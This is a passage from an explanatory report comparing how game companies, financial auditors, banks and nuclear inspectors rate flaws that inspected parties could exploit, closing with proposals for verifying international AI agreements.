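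Roblox, whose users build and share their own games, considers how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much it would affect users and the company. In its March 2026 rules, Roblox encourages reports of certain flaws that cheaters use to crash game servers, and forbids researchers to distribute cheats. It doesn't specify in those rules how serious different kinds of cheats are.

### When the owner modifies the console

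Console makers have to decide whether an owner who takes control of a console has broken its security. Microsoft's *XBOX Bounty Program* pays $400 to $20,000, depending on severity and impact, but only for flaws in the Xbox network and services. Microsoft asks for flaws that directly affect customers' security. Fraud and problems caused by a user's own settings or actions typically earn nothing, and the rules don't mention cheats or modified consoles. A researcher who found a way to alter an Xbox at home would therefore have no listed category for reporting it. Microsoft may still care about such a flaw and handle it outside the program.

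Nintendo took the verifier's side much more openly. Its bounty programme began in 2016 with the handheld 3DS, and Fortune (2016) reported that the aims included preventing piracy and cheating. After adding the Switch to the programme, Nintendo listed changes to games and saved data as forms of cheating it wanted to prevent. It also asked for flaws that would let someone take over the console's kernel, which an owner would need to do to run unapproved software.

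Owners who modify consoles often say they only want to run their own programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nintendo Offers $20K to Hack the Switch* acknowledged this but pointed out that the same access can also let people run pirated games or harmful software. Nintendo therefore cares less about the owner's purpose than about what the flaw makes possible.

Nintendo offered rewards of $100 to $20,000 and said that a flaw was more important if it was severe or easy to exploit. It didn't disclose how it calculated the rewards, and it promised not to publish the amounts it paid. It also made researchers keep quiet after it released a fix, usually for two to four weeks, because consoles would remain vulnerable until their owners updated them, which an owner who wants to cheat has a strong incentive not to do.

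None of these companies' current public rules includes a severity scale for cheats, and the only example is Epic's old one. Some may use a scale privately. Activision, which publishes *Call of Duty*, runs a private bounty programme and has separate forms for reporting security flaws and cheaters. Krafton, the company behind *PUBG*, also handles flaws in a game's client and servers through a private programme, so outsiders can't see whether it would count a new cheat as a serious flaw, or as a flaw at all.

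## How do auditors and banks rate weaknesses that the audited company or the customer can exploit?

Financial audit has a public severity scale, and companies must publish their worst ratings, whereas game companies mostly keep their ratings of cheats private. The verifier is an outside auditor, who checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors. The inspected party is the company, especially its senior managers, who may gain from false accounts through bonuses or a higher share price. They also run the bookkeeping that the auditor examines.

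The scale applies to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Common controls include requiring a second employee to approve each payment and comparing the company's cash records with its bank statements every month. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron's, requires managers of companies listed in the United States to assess their controls every year. Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on them.

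### Three grades and two tests

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, defines three grades of fault in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal controls. Amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 do not change the grading rules.

| Grade | Meaning | Who hears about it from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work | Management |
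| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Management, the audit committee and the public |

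To choose a grade, the auditor considers how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. A "reasonable possibility" means anything more than a remote chance, and the auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on it. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The likelihood of a misstatement depends on matters such as how much judgement a figure requires and how easily someone could steal the asset or falsify the record. To judge the misstatement's possible size, the auditor looks at the amounts exposed. Suppose a company's records show $3 million of spare parts, and a misstatement would have to reach about $5 million to matter to investors on size alone. Poor control over the parts could let the company overstate them by at most $3 million, the whole recorded amount. Poor control over unpaid bills is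 more worrying, because a company that has recorded $3 million of bills might really owe $30 million.

The PCAOB tells auditors to rate a weakness by the misstatements the controls could miss, so a company with accurate accounts can still have a material weakness. CVSS, by contrast, lets analysts lower a score when they know of no attacks.

Other controls can reduce a weakness's severity if they are precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A finance director's monthly review of the accounts may compensate for a careless clerk if it would catch a $5 million error, even if it would miss a $50,000 one. That review doesn't protect against manipulation by the finance director. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether controls depend on one another, for much the same reason that two cameras in the host's building may not count as two independent checks. Several minor deficiencies in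 the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

The auditor's own work doesn't count as a compensating control, so if the auditor finds a material error that the company's controls would have missed, the PCAOB treats the discovery as a sign of a material weakness. This is a sensible way to stop companies relying on the auditor to do their bookkeeping. It also means the three grades cover only the company's part of the verification system. An auditor's bad testing method gets no grade, although the PCAOB may criticise or punish the audit firm for it.

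An auditor who finds even one material weakness, the most severe grade, must give an adverse opinion, which states that the company's internal controls are not effective. A company with one material weakness gets the same opinion as a company with nine, so investors have to read the descriptions to tell them apart. Auditors don't have to search for less severe deficiencies, and the PCAOB forbids them to report that they found none.

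### Fraud at the top

Fraud by senior managers indicates a material weakness, "whether or not material" in amount. For example, a finance director might claim a few thousand dollars of false expenses at a company with billions in revenue. Investors wouldn't notice the money, but the same person can tell the accounting staff what to record. The grade reflects how much harm that person could do, and the amount stolen is a poor measure of that.

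Most controls protect a company from its employees, much as domestic safeguards protect a state's nuclear material from thieves, but managers can override these controls. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, explains that managers can order employees to falsify records, or ask them to help, while the controls still appear to work. For example, requiring two people to approve every payment gives little protection against fraud by a manager who supervises them both.

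The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to check for override. They look for suspicious journal entries, which are the individual additions and corrections that make up the accounts. Warning signs can include a round number, an account the company seldom uses, or an entry made by someone who doesn't normally make them. Auditors also compare last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether managers tend to err in a convenient direction, and ask whether large and unusual transactions had a genuine business reason.

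Auditors outside the United States often follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which more than 130 jurisdictions use. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so companies that report by calendar year will first be audited under it for 2027. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) revised the British version, *ISA (UK) 240*, in March 2026, and it applies from the same date.

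The IAASB requires auditors to treat management override as a fraud risk in every audit, whatever they think of the managers. Its stated reason is that managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. An auditor who has worked well with the same finance director for ten years still has to test the journal entries. The IAEA similarly requires inspectors to treat every operator as a potential adversary, and under both rules nobody has to accuse anyone to justify a check.

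However, auditors start from a milder assumption than inspectors. An IAEA assessor assumes an attacker with national laboratories, while the PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Audits rarely involve checking whether a document is genuine, and the PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in forgery. An auditor who assumed skilled forgery throughout the company would have to reject nearly all the paperwork, and few companies could afford the audit. Still, the managers whom the override checks are meant to catch can exploit the milder assumption.

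Managers who know which warehouses an auditor always visits can make sure those are in order, so the IAASB and the PCAOB both try to limit what managers can predict. The IAASB requires some unpredictability in what auditors test, when they test it and how much they test. The PCAOB suggests surprise visits to count cash or stock.

The revised international standard also requires more of auditors once they suspect fraud. According to the IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), they must learn enough about every suspected fraud to judge its effect on the audit, and can then set aside only those that are "clearly inconsequential". If they find a misstatement due to fraud, they must also reconsider evidence they have already accepted, including what managers told them. A small fraud can therefore undermine much more of the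 audit than its size suggests. US rules may change too, as the American regulator, the PCAOB, set out to consider whether AS 2401 needed revising in its project on *consideration of fraud in financial statement audit*.

### Small but deliberate misstatements

Accountants often treat a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial. Managers who know about this threshold can exploit it by overstating profits by 4%.

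The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, considered almost exactly this case in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999). The bulletin describes a company whose misstatements raised its net income by 4%. The SEC's staff said that neither the company nor its auditor could assume that this was immaterial. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step, but said that relying on one exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

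SAB 99 lists circumstances in which a small misstatement may matter to investors. The misstatement might turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keep the company within the terms of a loan, or trigger a manager's bonus. If a company loses $1 million and reports a profit of $1 million, the difference could be less than 0.1% of its revenue, but many investors would care a great deal whether it made or lost money.

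The SEC staff argued that intent may also be evidence of materiality, because managers who bother to falsify a figure presumably believe that investors will react to it. They didn't say that a deliberate misstatement is automatically material. Their argument uses the attacker's judgement as a measure of severity, so it works less well if the manager was mistaken or was hiding something that mattered only to the manager's own career.

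An intentional misstatement can be unlawful even if it is immaterial, because US law separately requires companies to keep reasonably accurate books. The staff thought it unlikely that managers could ever reasonably leave known errors in place to adjust reported profits. They were more tolerant of insignificant errors from ordinary bookkeeping, so two errors of the same size can have very different consequences depending on how they arose.

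Unlike the IAEA's significant quantities, the SEC staff's approach takes account of intent, which makes it harder to apply consistently. Two auditors may agree that profits are overstated by 4% but disagree about why the managers overstated them.

Managers can't offset one misstatement with another either. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct, but the accounts may still mislead investors into thinking the business is growing.

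### Letters from the bank

An auditor can check how much cash a company has by asking its bank. The bank's reply, called a confirmation, is usually better evidence than the company's own records, if it really comes from the bank.

Auditors who let a company handle its own bank confirmations can miss invented cash, as happened at Satyam Computer Services, an Indian outsourcing company with shares listed in New York. In January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed that 50.4 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion) of the 53.6 billion that Satyam had reported as cash and bank balances did not exist. The SEC found in 2011 that the auditors, from PricewaterhouseCoopers' Indian affiliates, had let Satyam's managers control the sending and receiving of the confirmations, and that the managers had supplied false ones. The affiliates paid $6 million to settle with the SEC and $1.5 million to settle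 with the PCAOB.

Satyam's auditors let confirmation responses pass through the managers they were checking, so the managers didn't need to defeat a sophisticated check. The PCAOB continued to find problems with confirmations in other audits, and took enforcement action when auditors failed to keep control of the process (Federal Register, 2023). These problems were part of the reason it replaced its old standard.

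The replacement, the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the request directly to the bank or customer, and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, such as the company, the auditor must ask the sender to resend it directly to the auditor. Without a direct reply, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence, so a letter that has passed through the company's hands has no value as a confirmation.

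Tolk and Zendel set a similar requirement for nuclear instruments, but auditors have an advantage because the bank is already outside the company's control. For cash held by a third party, the PCAOB now requires auditors either to get confirmation from that party or to access its records directly, for example by viewing the balance on the bank's secure website.

Auditors often send requests through an electronic service, which creates a new place where someone could interfere with them. The auditor must check how the service prevents interception and whether the company could override its protections, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could override them, the auditor must not use the service.

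An auditor who asks a bank or customer to confirm a balance can state the figure or leave a blank for them to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because there is no figure to approve without checking, but it takes more effort and fewer recipients may reply. Some requests ask for an answer only if the figure is wrong. The PCAOB doesn't accept these as sufficient on their own, since a missing reply could mean that the recipient agreed, never received the request or didn't bother to check.

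Contacting a third party directly still fails if that party is working with the managers to deceive the auditor. The PCAOB acknowledges that auditors may receive false confirmations this way and requires them to consider what they know about the third party's motives, though they may know little.

### Companies grade themselves first

Before the auditor gives an opinion, the company's managers assess its controls themselves, and they may not base that assessment on the auditor's tests. They must also state in writing that they have told the auditor about every deficiency they found. If they refuse, the auditor must resign or decline to give an opinion. An arms inspectorate has no comparable option, because withdrawing would leave the state with no inspections.

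Managers know the company best, so asking them first is an efficient way to find problems, but it also lets the most likely attackers influence how severely those problems are rated. To limit this influence, the PCAOB requires the auditor's report to describe any material weakness that managers leave out and point out the omission. Auditors also can't accept a control as effective just because staff say it is. They have to observe it, inspect documents or repeat the work themselves.

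The auditor's opinion describes the controls on one date, normally the last day of the financial year, so managers can also avoid an adverse opinion by fixing a weakness in time. For example, a company that finds a material weakness in March and fixes it well before December can receive a clean opinion. This encourages prompt repair, which is good for investors, but readers of the opinion won't learn that the accounts were exposed for part of the year.

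Publishing material weaknesses is much less dangerous than publishing flaws in nuclear seals. A company's senior managers probably know its weaknesses already, so publication mostly informs investors, who are the people at risk. A dishonest clerk might learn something useful, but the company can fix the weak control.

Publishing a material weakness embarrasses the company, which gives managers a reason to argue for a lower grade. The auditor reports a significant deficiency, the next grade down, only to managers and the audit committee, so the choice between the two grades determines whether the public learns of the weakness.

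### How many weaknesses go unreported?

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies disclose the weaknesses they have. Researchers normally can't tell whether a company that reports no weakness has one, so Rice and Weber studied companies that later corrected false accounts and whose errors could be traced to poor controls. All of these companies had weaknesses while their accounts were wrong.

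Rice and Weber (2011) report that only 32.4% of the companies they studied had disclosed a material weakness at the time. The rest, with their auditors, had reported that their controls were effective. The proportion that disclosed also fell over the period, so a drop in reported weaknesses didn't necessarily mean that controls were improving.

Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were large, needed outside funding, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to disclose one if they had recently changed auditor or management, or if the auditor had done more work. These patterns are consistent with incentives affecting the grade but don't prove it, since large companies, for example, may have weaknesses that are harder to find.

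A later, larger study by Rice, Weber and Wu followed 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to the American Accounting Association. Only 134 of them, or 20%, had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted afterwards that their controls had been weak. Among companies that reported a weakness at some point, 30% had done so beforehand, which is close to the earlier result.

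Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that, among these companies, those that had failed to report their weaknesses were more likely to face penalties later. Lawsuits and changes of management after a correction were more common at companies that had reported their weaknesses. Investors may have found it easier to sue a company that had already admitted to poor controls. A manager who knew these results would have little incentive to choose the higher grade.

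Both studies cover only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. They leave out companies that found and fixed a weakness before anything went wrong, which would be the scheme's successes. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a correction. The 32.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies report weaknesses in general, but it is better evidence about the cases that hurt investors most.

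### Do reported weaknesses predict fraud?

Some accountants doubted that rating controls would help against fraud. William Kinney, an accounting professor, argued in 2005 that better controls were unlikely to do much about managers who override them. Thomas Golden, a fraud specialist at PricewaterhouseCoopers, said that controls had "little to no effect against collusion", which he thought was present in most major accounting frauds. If they were right, auditors would be rating controls that the people committing fraud could bypass.

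Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, compared auditors' opinions on larger US companies with frauds that came to light in the three years after each opinion. According to the paper's 2015 draft, they collected 14,093 opinions for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007, of which 1,488, or about 11%, reported at least one material weakness. They identified 127 fraud cases from settled lawsuits and government enforcement actions, and more than 90% of these named the chief executive or the finance chief.

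Donelson and colleagues matched 1,406 companies that had material weaknesses with 1,406 that didn't but were similar in size, losses, mergers and other characteristics. Fraud later emerged in 2.49% of the companies with material weaknesses (about 35 cases) and 0.92% of those without (about 13). The same fraud could count in more than one year, so the number of separate frauds may be smaller. The difference is still hard to attribute to chance, and a second method that used all the opinions gave a similar result.

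Some weaknesses affect a single process, such as recording sales, while others affect the whole company, such as poorly trained accountants or an ineffective audit committee. Only the company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a material weakness, just five were in the area where the auditor had found a problem. Donelson and colleagues concluded that company-wide weaknesses make it easier for managers to commit fraud anywhere in the accounts.

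Both kinds of weakness can receive the same grade, so an investor who looks only for the words "material weakness" would miss the more useful part of the report. The IAEA's ranking method handles this better because it gives extra weight to a check that blocks several routes to a weapon.

Another explanation is that a published weakness attracts lawyers and regulators, who then find frauds they would have missed at other companies. Donelson and colleagues removed cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, and the link remained. They also found that companies with weaknesses scored higher on a measure of suspicious accounts that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. These tests make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

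Auditors report a material weakness before only a minority of frauds. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* puts the figure at 36 of 127 cases, or 28%. False alarms were also common, in the sense that no fraud emerged within three years at about 97.5% of the matched companies with weaknesses. But the rating is also meant to warn of honest mistakes, which are much more common than fraud.

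Kinney and Golden were therefore partly right. Most of these frauds occurred despite strong controls, although fraud was more likely where controls were weak. The opinions date from the first years of the US rules, when companies and auditors were still learning to use the grades, so today's figures could differ.

### When the customer cheats the bank

Some of the customers that banks check try to cheat them. First-party fraud is fraud by the bank's own customer, using their own account or giving false information about themselves. The customer might borrow money with no intention of repaying it, lie about income to get a mortgage, or buy something by card and then tell the bank that a thief made the purchase. In third-party fraud, someone else uses the customer's account or identity.

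In 2020, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published the FraudClassifier model, which banks can voluntarily use to classify payment fraud. An analyst first records whether an authorised or unauthorised party initiated the payment. If the party was authorised, the analyst then records whether someone manipulated that person or the person acted fraudulently.

| What happened | Who initiated the payment? | What kind of fraud? |
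|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen password to send money | Unauthorised party | Someone else used the account |
| A customer pays a builder who doesn't exist | Authorised party | The customer was the victim of a trick |
| A customer pays for a television, then denies having done so | Authorised party | The customer acted fraudulently |

This first step separates problems that need different remedies. A stronger password would help in the first case but not in the third, where the customer is entitled to use it. CVSS gives an attack a lower score for needing a password, whether or not the attacker is entitled to use it. The Federal Reserve's last category is slightly wider than first-party fraud because it also covers an employee who embezzles by making payments from an employer's account. The model sorts frauds by type but doesn't rate their severity.

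Banks generally decide which gaps to fix first by looking at how much money they lose, what share of frauds their checks detect, and how many honest customers they stop by mistake. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 refund claims a month, of which 200 are false. Its checks catch 120 of the false claims (60%) and wrongly flag 294 of the 9,800 honest ones (3%). If the average false claim is for $300, the 80 that get through cost the bank $24,000 a month. If the bank also misses five fraudulent loan applications a month, worth $15,000 each, it loses another $75,000. It would probably fix the loan gap first, even though that gap involves far fewer frauds.

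The bank might be able to tighten its checks on refunds to catch 160 false claims a month instead of 120, but it would then flag 10% of honest claims instead of 3%. It could sensibly leave the gap open, because reviewing the 726 extra flagged claims at $20 each would cost $14,520 a month, while the tighter checks would save only another $12,000. That cost doesn't include any harm to the 686 extra honest customers whose claims the bank would stop.

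An inspectorate would find it harder to reason this way. A bank can write off $24,000 and try again next month, and a hundred small losses are no worse for it than one large loss of the same total. But if one government hides enough plutonium for a weapon, other governments' good behaviour doesn't offset the harm.

Loss figures are also less reliable when the customer commits the fraud. The victim of a third-party fraud usually notices missing money and complains, but a first-party fraud has no victim other than the bank to report it. A borrower who never meant to repay looks much like one who lost a job, and the bank may record both as bad debts. It could then conclude that its checks on new borrowers are working well because much of the fraud isn't counted as fraud.

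EU payment rules that began to apply in 2019 let payment companies skip an extra identity check on online card payments of up to €100 if their fraud rate was no higher than 0.13% by value. For payments of up to €500, where the possible loss was larger, the rate could be no higher than 0.01%.

Banks keep most of their own rankings confidential. They rarely publish the detection rate of a particular check, the score at which they block a payment, or the gaps they have decided to tolerate. They keep these details secret for the same reason as the IAEA. A customer who knew that a bank never questioned refund claims under $50 could repeatedly claim $49.

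## How are flaws rated when they harm an honest inspected party?

Verification equipment can harm the party that accepts it, even if that party follows every rule. An inspector's radiation detector might reveal a warhead's design, and a flaw in anti-cheat software might let criminals take over a player's computer.

CVSS's assumptions fit flaws that harm an honest inspected party much better than they fit cheating. The owner wants protection, and the attacker is an outsider who may lack access or passwords. If a spy would need an hour alone with the detector, the host's guards are a real obstacle, so an analyst can reasonably give the flaw a lower score. Wrongful accusations are harder to score because they often involve no attacker.

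### Safe to use, and no secrets out

Before a host lets inspection equipment near its warheads, the host certifies the equipment to make sure it is safe and leaks no secrets, and the inspectors authenticate it to make sure its readings are true. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz describes both checks as confirming that the device does what the two sides agreed and nothing else.

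Brotz counts even an ordinary commercial product as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it. Each side therefore wants to be the last to inspect a device in private, but only one can be.

An information barrier combines technology and procedures to keep secret measurements from inspectors while letting them confirm agreed facts. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that a barrier good at protecting the host's secrets is equally good at hiding the evidence inspectors need. A common compromise is to compare the secret measurement with an agreed threshold. Inspectors might then learn that a container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium, but not how much more.

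### A green light in Torland

The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to research warhead verification together. The initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in Norway in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling its last nuclear bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

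The two countries designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. A detector measured the gamma radiation from a sealed container, and a program compared the result with the host's declaration. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant there was too little or none. The device then deleted all its data.

The deletion protected the host. To reassure the inspectors, the designers used standard electronic parts in separate modules. Before the measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the removed one. After the measurement, they could still check every module except the one that had processed the data.

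Deleting the data could also hurt an honest host. If a faulty device showed a red light, the host would have no stored reading to help prove its innocence. It could ask for another measurement, but a consistent fault would produce another red light.

The light was green all four times. Luvania's inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the dismantlement process, and Torland was satisfied that its secrets were safe. The Initiative acknowledged "obvious weaknesses" on both sides:

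- Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised.
- Some seals began to peel off painted walls. In a real inspection, that might have cast suspicion on an honest host.
- No measurement could prove that the object was one of Torland's bombs in the first place.

The Initiative described these weaknesses without rating their severity. The participants only simulated the certification and authentication of the equipment, so the exercise didn't show whether either side would have approved it for real warheads.

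Torland's team reported that a host has to give inspectors enough evidence while protecting its secrets, and doesn't want to be "unjustly accused" of cheating or obstruction. It also warned that several harmless answers can become sensitive when combined. A host that rated each possible leak separately could therefore underestimate the danger.

The conflict was sharper in December 2010, when Norway played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The hosts withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors couldn't identify how the host might divert material, or judge how well their seals and detector would work. A cheating host could have refused the same requests and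 given the same reason as an honest one.

The Initiative later developed the barrier to check whether plutonium was weapons grade, using the ratio of two isotopes. It tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on standard samples in 2014. It used the results to evaluate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but its 2015 report doesn't include those rates or define acceptable ones. The Initiative called the barrier a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

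### Whose doubts count for more?

MacArthur and colleagues noticed an apparent imbalance in which the host needs "total confidence" that the equipment will protect its secrets, while the inspectors need only "appropriate" confidence in its readings. One reason may be that inspectors can often repeat a doubtful measurement, but a host can't take back a warhead design once it has leaked.

They thought two things would reduce the imbalance. Most such treaties are reciprocal, so a host that takes advantage of its position will soon be the one inspecting. Either side can also veto the equipment. Reciprocity doesn't help in a case like Torland's, where only one of the two countries has weapons to inspect.

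They proposed that the two sides design the equipment together and that the host certify several copies before the inspectors chose among them at random, as in the earlier example of the ten detectors. The host would get the last private look at the device in use, and the inspectors could still take an identical copy home and examine it.

Hosts and inspectors can still clash when they work jointly. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the host expected an equal say in authentication, partly because careless checks could lead to "wrongful non-verification" of the treaty. The inspectors hadn't expected to justify their decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts that they found the host's requests intrusive, and that their refusals made the host doubt their sincerity. The host's concern was reasonable, since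 it would be blamed for a false result, but a host could also use its say in authentication to protect a rigged device.

These two countries could at least test their methods on real warheads. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) explains that a 1958 agreement lets them share classified nuclear information, so a barrier that failed during a test would not cause a security breach.

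### What Riot pays for

Game companies ask players for a similar kind of trust. A flaw in Vanguard's kernel driver could give an attacker control of a player's whole computer. In April 2020, after players raised concerns, *A Message About Vanguard From Our Security & Privacy Teams* (Hymes, Hillick and colleagues, 2020) announced special rewards for reporting flaws that would "undermine the security and privacy of players".

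Fersch, in *Riot Games offers $100k bounty for LoL & Valorant hackers*, lists the maximum rewards:

| Type of attack | Running code in the kernel | Unauthorised access to data |
|---|---|---|
| Over a network, with no action by the player | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Over a network, if the player does something | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Local, to gain higher privileges | $35,000 | $25,000 |

The $100,000 maximum goes back to April 2020 (McAloon, 2020, *Riot posts $100,000 bug bounty to track down flaws in Valorant's anti-cheat*). The full list is more recent, because it appeared on a site that Fersch joined in October 2024. In April 2026, Riot's public page on reporting flaws gave no amounts and referred researchers to its listing on HackerOne, a bug bounty site, so the figures may have changed.

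The table ranks attacks by their danger to players, in the same order as CVSS. For easy attacks that do the greatest possible damage within one system, CVSS 3.1 gives 9.8 to a network attack that needs no action by the user, 8.8 to one that needs such action, and 7.8 to a local attack by someone with an ordinary user's rights. Riot's rewards fall faster than these scores, and the reward for the local attack is about a third of the top amount.

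A cheater would rank these attacks differently, because someone cheating on their own computer gains nothing from being able to attack it remotely. A flaw that only stopped Vanguard from noticing a cheat might be very valuable to them, but the table has no row for it. Riot pays for some cheats and exploits elsewhere in its programme, though PC Gamer's *Riot is flexing its anticheat Vanguard by placing a bounty* describes these rewards as slightly smaller.

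Riot has also broadened what it counts as harm to players. Sports Illustrated's *Riot Games Offers 100k Bounty to Hackers* reports that in November 2024 the company added rewards for attacks that interrupt play. According to PC Gamer, a flaw that lets an attacker disconnect specific players can earn up to $100,000, as much as one that lets an attacker take over a computer remotely.

### An anti-cheat driver in criminal hands

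Criminals have already misused a different company's anti-cheat driver. In late July 2022, a group spreading ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, used the driver from the game *Genshin Impact* to shut down a victim's security software. Trend Micro warned in *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* that criminals could build the driver into any malware. People who had never installed the game could therefore also be at risk.

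A comparable flaw in Vanguard would probably be in the lowest-paid row of Riot's table, because the criminals used the driver to gain privileges on a computer they had already reached. That ranking is reasonable for a single flaw, but criminals often combine several, and the last step may cause most of the damage. The case doesn't show how common such misuse is.

In June 2026, Riot began letting players reduce their exposure by running the driver only while playing, provided they had certain security features switched on (Таран, 2026, *Riot Games' Vanguard Anti-Cheat Can Now Be Enabled Only While Playing*). About 35% of players already met the requirements (Koskinas, *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*). The same features make it harder for cheats to get into Windows, so they serve both the player's security and Riot's interest in fair play.

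### Wrongful bans, flags and alarms

Little public information exists about wrongful bans. PC Gamer criticised Ricochet, the anti-cheat software in *Call of Duty*, for repeatedly "shadowbanning innocent players" (restricting their accounts without openly banning them), but gave no rate. The same article mentions a wave of bans that affected 19,000 accounts. If 1% of those bans had been mistakes, 190 accounts would have been banned unfairly.

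According to Koskinas, about 0.7% of Riot's ranked PC matches involve a cheater. This figure is based on accounts Riot banned, so it doesn't measure how many bans were wrong.

A wrongly banned player loses access to the game and perhaps to everything they bought in it, while the company loses one customer. The player usually has to appeal to the company that imposed the ban. Riot's page on security flaws, for example, refers people with other account problems to Riot's own player support staff.

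Banks share more of the cost of their mistakes, because they have to pay staff to review flagged payments. The customer may still be unable to pay rent during the review. Some customers can appeal to an outsider. In Britain, customers unhappy with a bank's response to a complaint can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

In nuclear inspections, a false alarm wastes both sides' time and may bring the inspected state under suspicion. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state ask the agency's governing board to consider any question about how the agreement applies. It also provides for arbitration by an independent tribunal, but not over the most damaging finding, which is that the board can't verify that nobody has diverted material. In the UK-Norway exercise, the host could comment on the inspectors' report but couldn't overrule it.

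None of these fields has a well-known public scale for how badly a false accusation hurts the accused. CVSS has no metric for this harm either, although false evidence planted by an attacker would score as a loss of integrity.

### Stricter checks, more false alarms

Inspectors can make the trade-off between the two kinds of error explicit. In the earlier example, faulty scales raised the standard deviation of the plant's measurements to 4 kg. The table shows what happens at that plant as inspectors investigate smaller apparent losses. The last column assumes that the plant is honest, takes stock once a year and has measurement errors that are independent from year to year.

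| Smallest apparent loss that triggers an alarm | Chance of noticing a real loss of 8 kg | False alarm at one stocktake | At least one false alarm in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 16% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 9.3 kg | 37% | 1% | 18% |
| 6.6 kg | 64% | 5% | 64% |
| 5.1 kg | 76% | 10% | 88% |

An inspectorate that kept to the IAEA's usual false alarm rate of about 1% would miss the loss more than half the time. If it wanted to detect the loss three times out of four, it would almost certainly accuse an honest plant at some point. Repairing the scales would reduce missed losses and false accusations, so this kind of flaw harms both the verifier and the honest operator.

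Of these fields, nuclear material accounting has the clearest targets, because the IAEA publishes both its false alarm rate and the detection probabilities it aims for. The EU's payment rules set limits on fraud for companies that want to skip an extra identity check, but those limits don't count blocked payments from honest customers. Neither Riot's bounty figures nor its estimate of cheating includes a target for missed cheats or wrongful bans. The UK-Norway Initiative wrote in 2010 that any international discussion of confidence would ideally need some way to measure it.

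Openness creates a second trade-off. A player who knew exactly why Vanguard had flagged their computer could point out a mistake, but a cheat seller could use the same explanation to avoid detection next time. Hymes and colleagues wrote that they couldn't describe Vanguard in much technical detail without potentially compromising it. They said outside security experts had reviewed it, which offers players some reassurance without telling cheat sellers how it works, though players still have to trust reviewers they didn't choose.

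The UK-Norway Initiative could be much more open than anti-cheat developers, and planned to publish detailed reports on its barrier's design. It had built the barrier so that both sides could know how it worked and only the measurements had to stay secret. Anti-cheat software benefits more from keeping its methods secret because it has to recognise methods that cheat sellers keep changing.

However, Riot can be open about some requirements. Its new software shows players which security features they still need to switch on before they can run Vanguard only during play. The firmware requirement that followed the motherboard flaw was just as clear. An honest player can follow such instructions without proving their innocence, as long as the manufacturer has released any update they need and they can install it.

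## How do proposals for verifying AI rules treat flaws?

Nuclear inspectors, auditors and game companies judge flaws in systems they already use. Most systems for verifying international rules on AI are still proposals, so their designers have to decide in advance how much harm one flaw could do.

Suppose several governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful AI models, or to test such models before anyone used them widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, discuss three claims an inspector might want to check:

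- a country's AI chips are where it says they are;
- a data centre isn't using its chips for a training run above an agreed size;
- the model that a company submits for testing is the one it really uses.

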